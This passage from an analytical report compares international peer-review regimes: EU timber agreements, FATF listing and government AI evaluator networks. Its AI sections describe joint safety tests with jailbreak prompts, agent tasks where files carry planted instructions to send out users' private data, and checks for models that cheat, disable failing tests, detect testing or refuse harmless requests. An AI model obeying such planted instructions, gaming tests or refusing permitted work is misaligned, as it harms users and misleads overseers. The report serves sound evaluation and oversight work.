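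The EU had a reason to change the goal. A standard based on national law cannot stop deforestation that national law permits, and the joint committees could have closed that gap only if the producer governments were willing to change their laws. But in an experimentalist regime the parties revise the goals together, and the producer countries had no vote on whether legality was enough, even though they had helped to define it.

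### The end of the agreements with Cameroon and Liberia

On 8 July 2025 the EU's governments approved ending the agreement with Cameroon, which had been in force since December 2011. They said in *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1976* (2025) that Cameroon had not met its obligations, particularly to set up a licensing scheme. The EU had missed the deadline for declining to renew the agreement, so it proposed a joint declaration ending it on 30 November 2025. If Cameroon did not consent, the EU could still leave by giving twelve months' notice.

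Liberia's agreement took effect in December 2013. The *Council Decision on the termination of the Voluntary Partnership Agreement* (2025), drafted in November, states that repeated extensions had not produced a licensing scheme and that there was "little prospect" of one within a reasonable time. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved the termination with 92 percent in favour, according to the environmental news site Mongabay. The agreement ends twelve months after the EU formally notifies Liberia.

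Jean-Marc Germain, a French socialist member of the Parliament, told Mongabay that centrist, right-wing and far-right parties had pushed the termination through despite opposition from the Socialists and Democrats. But that group holds nearly a fifth of the seats and the termination passed with a majority of 92 percent, so many of its members must have voted in favour, abstained or stayed away.

The day before the vote, 38 civil society organisations from nine partner countries sent the EU a joint protest letter, which Fern's *As the EU terminates the EU-Liberia Voluntary Partnership Agreement* (2026) summarises. They accused the EU of ignoring the agreements' termination clauses and procedures for consulting local groups. They also warned that it was abandoning better laws, better tracking and an established place for civil society, while demanding that the same countries comply with the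 Deforestation Regulation. The complaint about termination clauses looks weak, since both agreements let either party leave on twelve months' notice. Losing the reforms is a stronger objection, because the EU's formal reasons concern licensing and include no assessment of the other reforms.

The length of the delay alone was not a good reason. Ghana had also issued no licences fourteen years after its agreement took effect, but it began issuing them less than two years later. At the fourteen-year point, though, Ghana and the EU had already agreed on the remaining steps, whereas the Council could see no such route to licensing for Liberia.

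### What the producer countries keep

When a country writes parts of a local standard into its own law, those parts can survive a change in European policy. Indonesia's legality system is compulsory even for businesses that never export to the EU, and Ghana can use its tracking system to collect fees and investigate suspicious shipments at home. A country that designed its AI evaluations only to satisfy a foreign regulator would be more vulnerable to policy changes abroad, because nobody at home would need the results if the regulator changed its test.

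Civil society groups have less protection. Much of their influence came from the EU insisting that governments listen to them. The EU is replacing the old approach with looser arrangements called Forest Partnerships, which Fern expects to carry fewer obligations and to give local watchdogs no formal oversight role. Civil society groups have no seats on the secretariats that make the partnerships' decisions. In its resolution on Liberia, the European Parliament asked the Commission to involve these groups and to keep funding the forums where they had met governments and companies.

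The remaining partner countries now know that they can lose their agreements if they progress slowly. This may speed some of them up, but they have also seen how quickly the reward shrank for Ghana, which did finish. Cameroon and Liberia no longer have the incentive, because European importers will still have to check whether timber from either country is legal, and neither can now earn a licence that would make those checks unnecessary.

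## The Financial Action Task Force: peer review backed by listing

Governments combine peer review with a public sanction to fight money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of governments based in Paris, sends assessors into each country, publishes their ratings and puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public list. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 as a temporary task force, mainly to deal with drug money. De Koker (2022) points out in *Regulatory impact assessment* that nobody planned for it to become the global standard-setter. Its standards now also cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them.

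FATF (2026) lists 38 countries and territories as members, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in 2023. Members include common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, civil-law countries such as France and Japan, and Saudi Arabia, whose legal system is based on Islamic law. Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply the same standards.

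### One standard for different legal systems

The Task Force's standards consist of 40 Recommendations, many of which state a result and leave each country to write its own law. Recommendation 9, for example, requires that financial secrecy laws not hinder implementation of the other Recommendations. A country could comply by rewriting its banking law or by adding an exception for investigators.

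Some Recommendations explicitly allow for different legal traditions. Countries disagree about whether a company, as opposed to its managers, can commit a crime. FATF asks for criminal penalties against companies that launder money, but accepts civil or administrative penalties where the fundamental principles of a country's law rule out criminal ones. Trusts, in which one person holds property for another's benefit, come from English law. Recommendation 25 also covers similar legal arrangements, such as the French *fiducie* and the German *Treuhand*, because they too can hide an owner.

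Countries can also misuse this freedom. FATF lets them exempt businesses that handle money only occasionally, provided the risk is low. In 2011 it reported that most countries based their exemptions on an impression of low risk, with little or no evidence. It then circulated examples of better practice that other governments could copy. A British business qualified only if, among other conditions, its annual turnover from financial activity was at most £64,000 and at most 5 percent of its total turnover. France exempted some money changers, mainly hotels, travel agencies and similar businesses, and FATF accepted this on condition that the authorities monitored them.

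### From evaluation to listing

Experts from other countries and international organisations carry out each mutual evaluation, FATF's form of peer review. The regional bodies, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank use the same written method, according to FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology*. The assessors interview officials and businesses in the country and draft a report, which the member governments discuss and adopt at a plenary meeting. Unlike the hosts of the employment meetings, the country under review can't present only its successes.

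A country under review can defend itself. Delegates from Mexico and the United States told the political scientist Mark Nance about domestic laws that reviewers had first judged non-compliant. After the delegates explained to the other members how these laws worked in their own legal systems, the members raised the rating to "partially compliant".

Each report also goes through a quality and consistency review before publication (FATF, 2025). This is a weaker check on comparability than the water experts had, because FATF doesn't normally have two teams assess the same country independently.

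Governments then report on their progress, and those with more to fix enter enhanced follow-up. Countries with the most serious weaknesses may go on the "grey list", formally called Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) states that a listed country has committed to correct its weaknesses within an agreed time. The "black list" contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that FATF calls on governments to take countermeasures against the first two and to require extra checks on business with Myanmar.

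Monaco recently went through the whole process. MONEYVAL, the regional body under the Council of Europe, adopted its evaluation of Monaco in December 2022. Monaco made some reforms over the next eighteen months, but FATF still put it on the grey list in June 2024. The government agreed to an action plan that included more requests to other countries to find and seize criminal assets, tougher penalties and better-staffed courts. In September 2026 the government reported major progress, and FATF was planning a visit (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco reports major progress in anti-money laundering fight, FATF plans on-site visit*). By mid-October FATF had found the plan substantially complete (NEWS.MC, 2026, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*), and on 30 October it removed Monaco from the list. The process took almost four years, including 28 months on the list.

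Other countries move more slowly. At the same October meeting, FATF put Vietnam on notice for delaying its reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, Reuters).

### Why FATF began to rate results

FATF has changed what it measures several times. In the early 1990s governments answered a yes-or-no questionnaire on whether they had implemented each Recommendation. The answers gave too little information, so FATF asked for fuller ones and began to send assessors, who still looked mainly at whether the right laws existed. From 2004 they also examined whether governments were carrying out those laws. A 2009 handbook added a few pages on how to judge whether the system worked.

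These rounds led FATF to make effectiveness a main subject of evaluation. A country could pass the laws its assessors asked for while its police seldom investigated laundering and its banks ignored suspicious customers. The campaign group Global Witness had proposed similar changes in 2012, but it is unclear whether the group influenced the decision.

The method adopted in 2013 produces two sets of ratings. Assessors rate technical compliance by comparing the country's laws and institutions with each of the 40 Recommendations, on a scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". They rate effectiveness on eleven "immediate outcomes", each scored as high, substantial, moderate or low. Recommendation 24, for example, covers the rules on identifying a company's beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls it. Outcome 5 covers whether investigators can get this information in practice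 and whether the country prevents criminals from misusing companies. A country that requires every company to register its owner but never checks the entries could get a good rating on Recommendation 24 despite a poor one on Outcome 5.

### The gap between laws and results

In its first public review of these ratings, FATF (2022) reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012. Results in practice were much worse: of the 120 countries with completed evaluations, 97 percent had only low or moderate effectiveness at preventing laundering through banks and other private businesses. Only 10 percent supervised those businesses effectively. On company ownership, 52 percent had adequate laws, but only 9 percent were substantially effective.

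The 76 percent is presumably an average across the Recommendations. It can't be the share of countries that met every Recommendation, since only 52 percent had adequate laws on ownership.

The comparison also exaggerates the gap. When countries improved their laws, FATF updated their technical ratings where possible, but it took the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluations. A country evaluated in 2015 that passed good laws in 2018 and enforced them from 2019 would appear in the review with good laws and poor results. But this timing difference is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 52 versus 9 percent.

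FATF began a new round of evaluations with reports on Belgium and Malaysia, published in December 2025. It wants to assess countries more often, concentrate on their main risks and give them specific actions to complete by a deadline. There are too few reports so far to calculate a new global figure. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* lists them in a separate table because assessors now judge laws against revised standards.

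The newest report, on the United States, came out on 1 December 2026. Assessors rated the country high or substantial on nine of the eleven outcomes (82 percent) and compliant or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 Recommendations (75 percent), according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026). Countries usually do better on compliance than on outcomes, but the United States did the opposite. It has capable investigators and financial supervisors, but its laws leave out lawyers, accountants, estate agents and most companies' owners. A single combined rating would have hidden both this pattern and the usual one.

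### A warning the United States could ignore

FATF rated the United States "low" on company ownership in 2016. A law enacted in January 2021 required companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, and reporting began in 2024. American companies had filed about 15 million reports by March 2025, when the Treasury exempted them from reporting. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains. The Treasury also plans to delete the information it has collected about Americans.

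According to Pycraft, the original rule was meant to cover 32 million companies, while the new one covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year. The assessors found no clear risk-based justification for part of this change and again rated the country "low". They asked it to restore reporting on American owners as part of a three-year programme.

The United States entered enhanced follow-up, which is separate from the grey list. The two are easy to confuse. Anadolu Ajansı's *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor* (2026), for example, used the Turkish for "increased monitoring", the official name of the grey list. The Treasury had headlined its press release on the evaluation with FATF's recognition that the American system was effective.

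### Shared learning or rules for outsiders

Nance argues that FATF is experimentalist because its Recommendations set framework goals, countries choose their own laws to meet them, and members review one another and revise both the Recommendations and the review method. Nance considers the lists a penalty default because FATF uses them to bring governments back into the process, without requiring full compliance first.

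FATF's history partly supports this argument. For its first decade, FATF had no formal policy for enforcing its standards, and some delegates explicitly rejected lists. It later threatened two of its members, Turkey for not making money laundering a crime and Austria for allowing anonymous bank accounts. The pressure eased once they cooperated, although they did not yet fully comply.

In 2000 FATF took a more coercive approach to non-members, judging them against 25 criteria and listing more than twenty of them within two years. The World Bank and the IMF refused to cooperate with FATF during this process, and FATF stopped adding countries after a few years. The present system, introduced in 2007, gives a country time to respond and lets it agree on a plan. Nance interprets this history as governments trying coercion, finding that it worked badly and changing their approach. But every country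 had left the old list by 2006, so one could also conclude that coercion had produced at least the laws FATF wanted.

The opposing view is that powerful countries wrote the rules and made others follow them. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, for example, attributes the global standard to pressure from the United States and the EU. Non-members can take part through their regional bodies, but the members make the decisions. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (June 2026) lists 22 jurisdictions, none of which is itself a member.

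That list alone doesn't prove favouritism. Members tend to have richer governments and stronger institutions, and FATF has listed some of them, including Turkey from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. The United States also did well on most outcomes, so keeping it off the list may have been a fair use of the ratings. Still, Monaco had to satisfy foreign inspectors to get off the list, while the United States could abandon its ownership rules for domestic companies and face only further reports.

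Nance better explains how the methods developed, but the opposing account better explains who has to act on the results. The shift from questionnaires to outcomes, for instance, placed new demands on the powerful members too, as Nance's account would suggest. Some of his evidence is now outdated. When he wrote in 2018, no country had moved from the grey list to the black list under the present system, but Myanmar did in 2022.

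### What listing costs

Many officials believe that listing damages an economy. The Economist's *How strongmen abuse tools for fighting financial crime* gives the usual explanation, that foreign banks retreat and less capital flows in. FATF doesn't ask banks to apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country, but other bodies may. In 2025, for example, the EU added Monaco to its own list of high-risk countries, which required European banks to examine business with Monaco more closely.

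Researchers disagree about how much listing harms a country financially. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimates that listing reduces capital inflows to developing and emerging economies by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Other researchers compared listing with four measures of financial flows and found no correlation with financial harm. When Nance asked a German treasury official for an example of a country that had suffered, the official had none and said people simply believed that listing did harm.

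The effect of listing is hard to isolate because FATF tends to list countries that already have weak institutions, and some are at war or in an economic crisis, so investors might have left anyway. Kida and Paetzold tried to control for such differences, but a statistical model can't include everything investors know about a country. The average effect may also hide large differences between a financial centre such as Monaco and a country with little foreign banking to lose.

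Fear of being listed can lead countries to reform even if listing does little damage. It can also lead them to adopt reforms mainly to stay off the list.

### Laws for the assessors, costs for customers

FATF acknowledges that many countries take a "tick box" approach, adopting laws and regulations without focusing on results. The ratings are consistent with this, but they can't show why a particular government passed a law. Some governments had only recently assessed their risks and hadn't had time to act on them. Researchers would need to follow a country for several years after its evaluation to tell whether it was reforming slowly or only pretending to reform.

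Some governments do act on the laws, but for their own purposes. According to The Economist, FATF's vague standards allow them to take strong measures on suspicion, without a conviction or even an allegation supported by evidence. Stephen Reimer of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told the magazine that the worst offenders are autocratic governments that want to look democratic. A law against terrorist financing gives such a government an internationally respectable reason to investigate a critical charity or freeze its account.

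FATF's rules also harm charities in countries whose governments have no such intention. Just Security's *Rethinking Risk* describes how financial crime rules hamper work including humanitarian aid and local conflict prevention, and calls FATF one of the key culprits. In 2001 FATF described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. It dropped this description in 2016, and in 2023 it revised the Recommendation again to discourage restrictions on charities that pose little risk. The participants therefore learned from the complaints, but the original wording stayed in place for fifteen years.

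For bank customers, the harm often comes from a simple calculation. Suppose a small charity's account earns a bank $500 a year, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will lead to a fine of $100 million. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The expected fine is

$100,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = $1,000

The bank is better off closing the account, even though the charity is almost certainly honest. This practice, which bankers call "de-risking", also affects migrants who send money home and small banks in poor countries that need a larger foreign bank to handle their payments. These customers may turn to cash or informal channels, which investigators find harder to trace.

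An evaluation can easily miss this damage. Assessors can ask how many suspicious transactions a bank reported, but a person who never got an account leaves no transactions to examine. FATF now has a project on unintended consequences, and De Koker argues for assessing the impact of FATF's rules more generally.

### What the threat of listing does to the evidence

The threat of listing solves the problem of getting governments to act on reviews, which the employment strategy never did. It gives a finance minister a reason to read the evaluation, find money for more investigators and make ministries cooperate. Governments also have to open their weaker institutions to outsiders. Monaco might have strengthened its courts and financial supervision without this pressure, but it would have had less reason to do so by a particular date.

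The threat of listing also gives officials a reason to hide what their peers most need to know. Suppose a supervisor discovers, shortly before an evaluation, that the country's banks have missed a common way of laundering money. Other countries would benefit from hearing about it, but disclosing it could lower the country's rating. An AI institute would have a similar reason to hide that its tests had missed a dangerous ability if its country's companies could lose access to a foreign market as a result.

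Governments also have an incentive to produce whatever the assessors can count. Monaco's action plan called for a sustained increase in requests to other countries for help. More requests could mean that prosecutors were pursuing more criminal assets, or that they were sending requests in cases with little chance of success. Assessors can tell the difference by examining individual cases, but that takes more time and expertise than checking whether the number has risen.

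FATF also holds "typology exercises", in which specialists from different countries discuss current cases, new laundering methods and countermeasures, including ones that failed. It has published the results since 1995. The exercises put less pressure on participants than peer review because countries receive no ratings. An investigator can therefore describe a failure without directly moving their country closer to the grey list.

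## The international network of government AI evaluators

The governments that test frontier AI have their own organisation, the Network, in which specialists from ten government bodies test AI models together and publish what they learn about testing. It resembles FATF's typology exercises more than its mutual evaluations, because members don't rate one another and lose nothing by not taking part.

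### Ten members and a change of name

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. Most take part through a national AI safety institute, and the EU takes part through the European Commission's AI Office.

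The members began with four priorities, according to a 2024 fact sheet on the launch from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that houses CAISI: pursuing safety research, developing best practices for testing, finding common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and sharing information widely. The commitments were loose. In their mission statement, which Canada's industry department (ISED) published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the members promised to share results from domestic evaluations only "as appropriate".

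China is the most important non-member, because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, including the two that CAISI and AISI examined in 2026. India is not a member either, although it hosted a global AI summit in February 2026 where the Network planned to meet. The United States and China began a separate dialogue on AI in September 2026, the month Xi Jinping visited the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*).

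At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members replaced "safety" in the Network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". Hersey and Yoo (2025) report in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that a draft document called this a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The 2024 mission had included encouraging a common approach to AI safety. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new aim is to build internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. The UK also became the Network's coordinator, responsible for turning the members' discussions into detailed guidance.

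The American government gives a more political reason for taking part. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI participates to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network's narrower focus on measurement probably made it easier for the United States to stay, since governments can agree on how to measure a capability without agreeing on whether it is dangerous. But the network is unlikely to admit China when one of its most powerful members uses it to counter authoritarian influence.

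### One model and three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three public benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether the model invents answers; and MMMLU, a test of knowledge in fourteen languages. The institutes knew the first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they wanted to find out whether three careful evaluators would get the same result.

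The Singaporean, American and British AI safety institutes tested the same model on GSM8K. All three gave it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than five percentage points. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that they shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that their software extracted the model's final answers differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

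A small difference in method may have survived. The American and British scores have margins of 0.5 and 0.6. If these are standard errors, the standard error of the difference between the scores is

√(0.5² + 0.6²) = 0.78

The remaining gap of 1.6 points is about twice that, which would happen by chance only about one time in twenty.

On SQuAD2.0 the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts:

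| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's answer that is right) and recall (the share of the right answer that it gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

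None of these scores is a mistake. The Americans had spent more time on their prompt, so they measured what the model could do with help, while the British measured what it did with very little help. If a law had set a threshold of 80, only the American result would have crossed it. The institutes found that reporting the range of scores from different prompts described the model better.

Only the American testers ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the testers had written all their reasoning examples in English, which may have widened the gap. Members suggested that native speakers help prepare such tests, and the next exercise focused on language.

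### Safety in ten languages

Every member except the United States took part in the second test, whose results date from February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) examined whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, behaved as safely in other languages as in English. The other languages were Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

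The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and 148 concerned privacy. The rest covered violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, with 100 prompts each. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems. A third model graded every response as acceptable or unacceptable. Speakers of each language then graded the responses, and their grades overrode the model's where they disagreed.

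On average, 85.1 percent of one model's responses and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. The report does not specify which model was which. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of those in English. Jailbreaks were the most effective at eliciting unacceptable responses, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of them. English was not always the safest language, since on privacy the best of the other languages scored about 8 points higher for one model and 14 for the other.

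The grading model disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 percent of the Japanese responses, 15.0 percent of the Telugu and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin. It often accepted responses that began with a warning and then helped anyway. One user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model being tested explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The grading model identified this recommendation and accepted the response, but the human grader thought the response encouraged the user.

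Canada's Cantonese graders found that the right answer to a safety test can depend on the country, just as healthy rivers contain different fish in Ireland and Finland. Better prompts could not solve this problem. The graders judged responses under Canadian law, and one copyright prompt concerned T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Helping someone copy the poem would be harmless there but could be a failure in a country with a longer copyright term. Vij and colleagues count this as a flaw in the test set. It also makes results harder for governments to compare, because two institutes can use identical methods and reach different conclusions that are both correct.

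### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

The same nine members ran a third, larger test, published in July 2025. It covered agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages (Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped). In some tasks, the user asks the agent to commit a crime. In others, the request is harmless, but a file or web page the agent reads contains a planted instruction, such as to send someone the user's private data. The rest are harmless requests that the agent could handle badly, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contains a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents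 could do no real damage.

Members divided the work more widely than before. France and Kenya contributed tasks. Members translated tasks and graded results in their own languages, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English results. The report calls the two agents Model A, which was larger and closed, and Model B, which was smaller and open. Model A passed 33 to 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of 46 percent. Model B passed 14 to 35 percent, with a mean of 23 percent.

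These rates are far below those of the language test, partly because only the agent test also counted it as a failure when a model refused a harmless request or could not use a tool. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. The members cautiously suggested that safety is harder to achieve in agents, but they also recommended reporting each kind of task separately.

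The differences between languages are also uncertain. For one model in one language with a pass rate of 40 percent, the standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 156) = 0.039

so the true rate could easily be 8 points higher or lower. Each combination of model and language ran only once.

Two further models graded the agents, and on average they disagreed with the human graders in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. These rates are worse than they sound because the human graders passed only about 35 percent of the runs, so a grader that failed every run without reading it would have disagreed with them about 35 percent of the time. The French team also found an unnecessary step in the grading prompt, in which the grading model identified the type of task, something the testers already knew. The team tried a version that dropped this step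 and added a question about whether the agent's tools had failed.

### How settings and faulty tasks changed the cyber results

For the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, E and F, on 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The United States did not take part, but the others used CAISI's version of Cybench. They gave each agent ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

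The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts at Intercode and a tenth of those at Cybench. The scoring rule would also have mattered, since pass@k would have given a much higher score than the average on Intercode. Each agent had mixed results on about half of the tasks there, succeeding on some attempts and failing on others.

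Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, worsened Model E's results but hardly changed Model F's. This difference may come from another setting rather than from the models themselves, because Model F could choose only among the 64 most likely tokens at each step, while Model E had no such limit. UK AISI's shorter account swaps the two models, probably by mistake, since the full report gives detailed scores and an explanation that fits them.

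The evaluators' own mistakes caused some failures that an institute looking only at the scores would have blamed on the model. Seah and colleagues searched the transcripts for signs of a faulty test environment, such as missing files or timeouts, and found them in 13 percent of Model E's failures and 40 percent of Model F's. In one task, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone ruined four of the ten attempts.

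Doubling the token limit to 5 million made almost no difference. The members advised evaluators to find the point at which extra tokens stop helping and set the limit above it. They also warned that stronger models might need more tokens, and AISI's 2026 comparison of token limits supported that warning.

### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed on in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points:

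1. Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it.
2. They should report their methods and reasons in enough detail for others to repeat the work.
3. They should choose settings to suit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its ordinary performance.
4. They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
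5. They should report each evaluation separately.
6. They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
7. They should give estimates of uncertainty and design tests whose results hold in the real world.
8. They should consider different languages and cultures.

These eight points are so general that few evaluators would object to them, and two institutes could follow all of them and still report SQuAD2.0 scores ten points apart. The points do reflect problems in the joint tests. They also reflect American work, since NIST notes that the consensus matches many of CAISI's existing efforts.

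The members also named five questions they could not yet answer, and by July four members had written posts on them. The posts by Canada, France and Singapore appear in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Canadian post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also mentions one by the EU's AI Office.

| Open question | Who took it up | What they propose |
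|---|---|---|
| Should evaluators start from a theory of how a capability could cause harm? | EU AI Office | A post on the risks and opportunities that evaluators test for |
| What should evaluators do first when resources are limited? | France | Work out which decision the results will inform, then start with light tests |
| What should evaluators publish, and what should they withhold? | Canada | Publish as much as possible, except details that help attackers or spoil the test |
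| How flexible should report templates be? | Canada, in passing | Use templates, but keep them flexible |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems as well as models? | Singapore | Build realistic settings and combine automated and human grading |

Canada's answer matters most for peer review. ISED distinguishes the public from trusted bodies such as the Network's members, which could receive jailbreak methods and other details that would be dangerous to publish. This is so far only a proposal in a blog post, but institutes cannot properly question each other's most sensitive evaluations without some arrangement of this kind.

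### The best practice document

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and released the first guidance document of the Network (NAAIMES), *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote it for third-party evaluators, which test models for businesses and governments but did not build them. The institutes have therefore written down good practice for others without formally binding themselves to it.

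The advice is that an evaluator should first define the ability to be measured, then survey existing benchmarks and reject those on which the best models all score about the same. Before trusting an automated grader, the evaluator should compare a sample of its grades with human grades. The evaluator should do small trial runs before the full test and keep complete logs, along with the exact versions of the model and the code. Afterwards, the evaluator should look for cheating, such as a model that finds the answers online or disables a test it is failing, and for signs that the model detected that it was being tested. Comparing the scores with the developer's can reveal that the evaluator tested a degraded copy of the model.

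Much of this builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. The Network adopted the draft's three principles for designing a test, which are comparable results, conditions that resemble real use, and controlled costs. The Network's document covers elicitation, which NIST calls "performance optimisation", in more detail than the American draft does, and refers readers to that draft for details on other subjects. This saved the members from writing two competing texts, but the main source for their common practice is a draft that one member wrote and can change by itself.

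The document leaves out agents, tests of safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people carry out harmful tasks, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Governments rely heavily on such tests to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. The document also leaves out the interpretation of results, which was part of the members' four priorities in 2024. According to UK AISI, the Network plans to turn to agents next.

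### Work in pairs

Since the third test, members have done some of their joint work in pairs. Agents in that test had mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, so Singapore and South Korea studied the problem further in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They gave agents twelve routine tasks, such as helping a new employee get started, and looked for five kinds of leak. In October 2026, about thirty specialists from Japan and South Korea held the two institutes' first joint technical workshop, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*. That month, Britain and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

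Two institutes can cooperate more closely than ten, and what they learn may later help the others. However, if each pair develops its own methods, the two institutes will be able to compare their results only with each other.

Relations between the two most experienced members have been less smooth. The Trump administration had asked American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models before release. It withdrew the request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). While the request stood, AISI, the Network's coordinator, risked losing early access to the models it most needed to test. It had no grounds for complaint, because the members had promised to share only "as appropriate".

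### How the Network measures up to the five steps

The Network does well on open discussion and local freedom. Developers, academics and campaigners have joined governments at its meetings, although China, one of the two leading AI powers, does not take part. Each institute tests as it likes. An experimentalist regime would require the institutes to explain their choices in return for this freedom, but the Network does not.

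The Network's framework goal of internationally recognised ways to measure advanced AI is suitably open, but its members have no way to measure progress towards it. The European water experts decided how far apart two countries' water-quality boundaries could be before one country had to change its own, whereas the Network has never stated how close two institutes' results must be to count as the same.

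Members have reviewed one another's methods, but only within the joint tests. When three institutes read each other's code and transcripts in 2024, they found errors that published scores would not have revealed. In other peer reviews, Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading, and the French team rewrote the grading prompt. But no decision depended on any of these exercises. CAISI and AISI used different methods to assess the cyber capability of GLM-5.2, and no Network procedure required them to explain the difference to each other or to the other eight members.

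The joint tests have led the members to revise their methods. After the language test, they stopped showing human graders the grading model's verdicts, added a second grading model, and began to record hallucinations and faulty reasoning separately from safety. Singapore also corrected a score. These changes are small, but they came from evidence, as experimentalist theory requires. The 2025 change in the Network's aim did not come from evidence, since the members attributed it to new priorities and the pace of AI development. There is no public sign that a joint test has made any institute change an evaluation its own government relies on.

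The Network sets no threshold of acceptable risk, and nobody could apply one to its later reports because they don't identify which model got which score. It also has no penalty default. The United States stayed out of two of the three tests but kept its membership and supplied the draft that the others used as the basis for their guidance. The lack of consequences has made the members unusually frank. Singapore published its first GSM8K score beside the corrected one, which it might not have done if a lower score had let a model onto the market.

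## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The European Union, unlike the Network, can make developers act on test results. Its 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them and reduce the risks they find. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The local units here are companies, which choose many of their own tests and thresholds and explain them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

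### Which models the law covers

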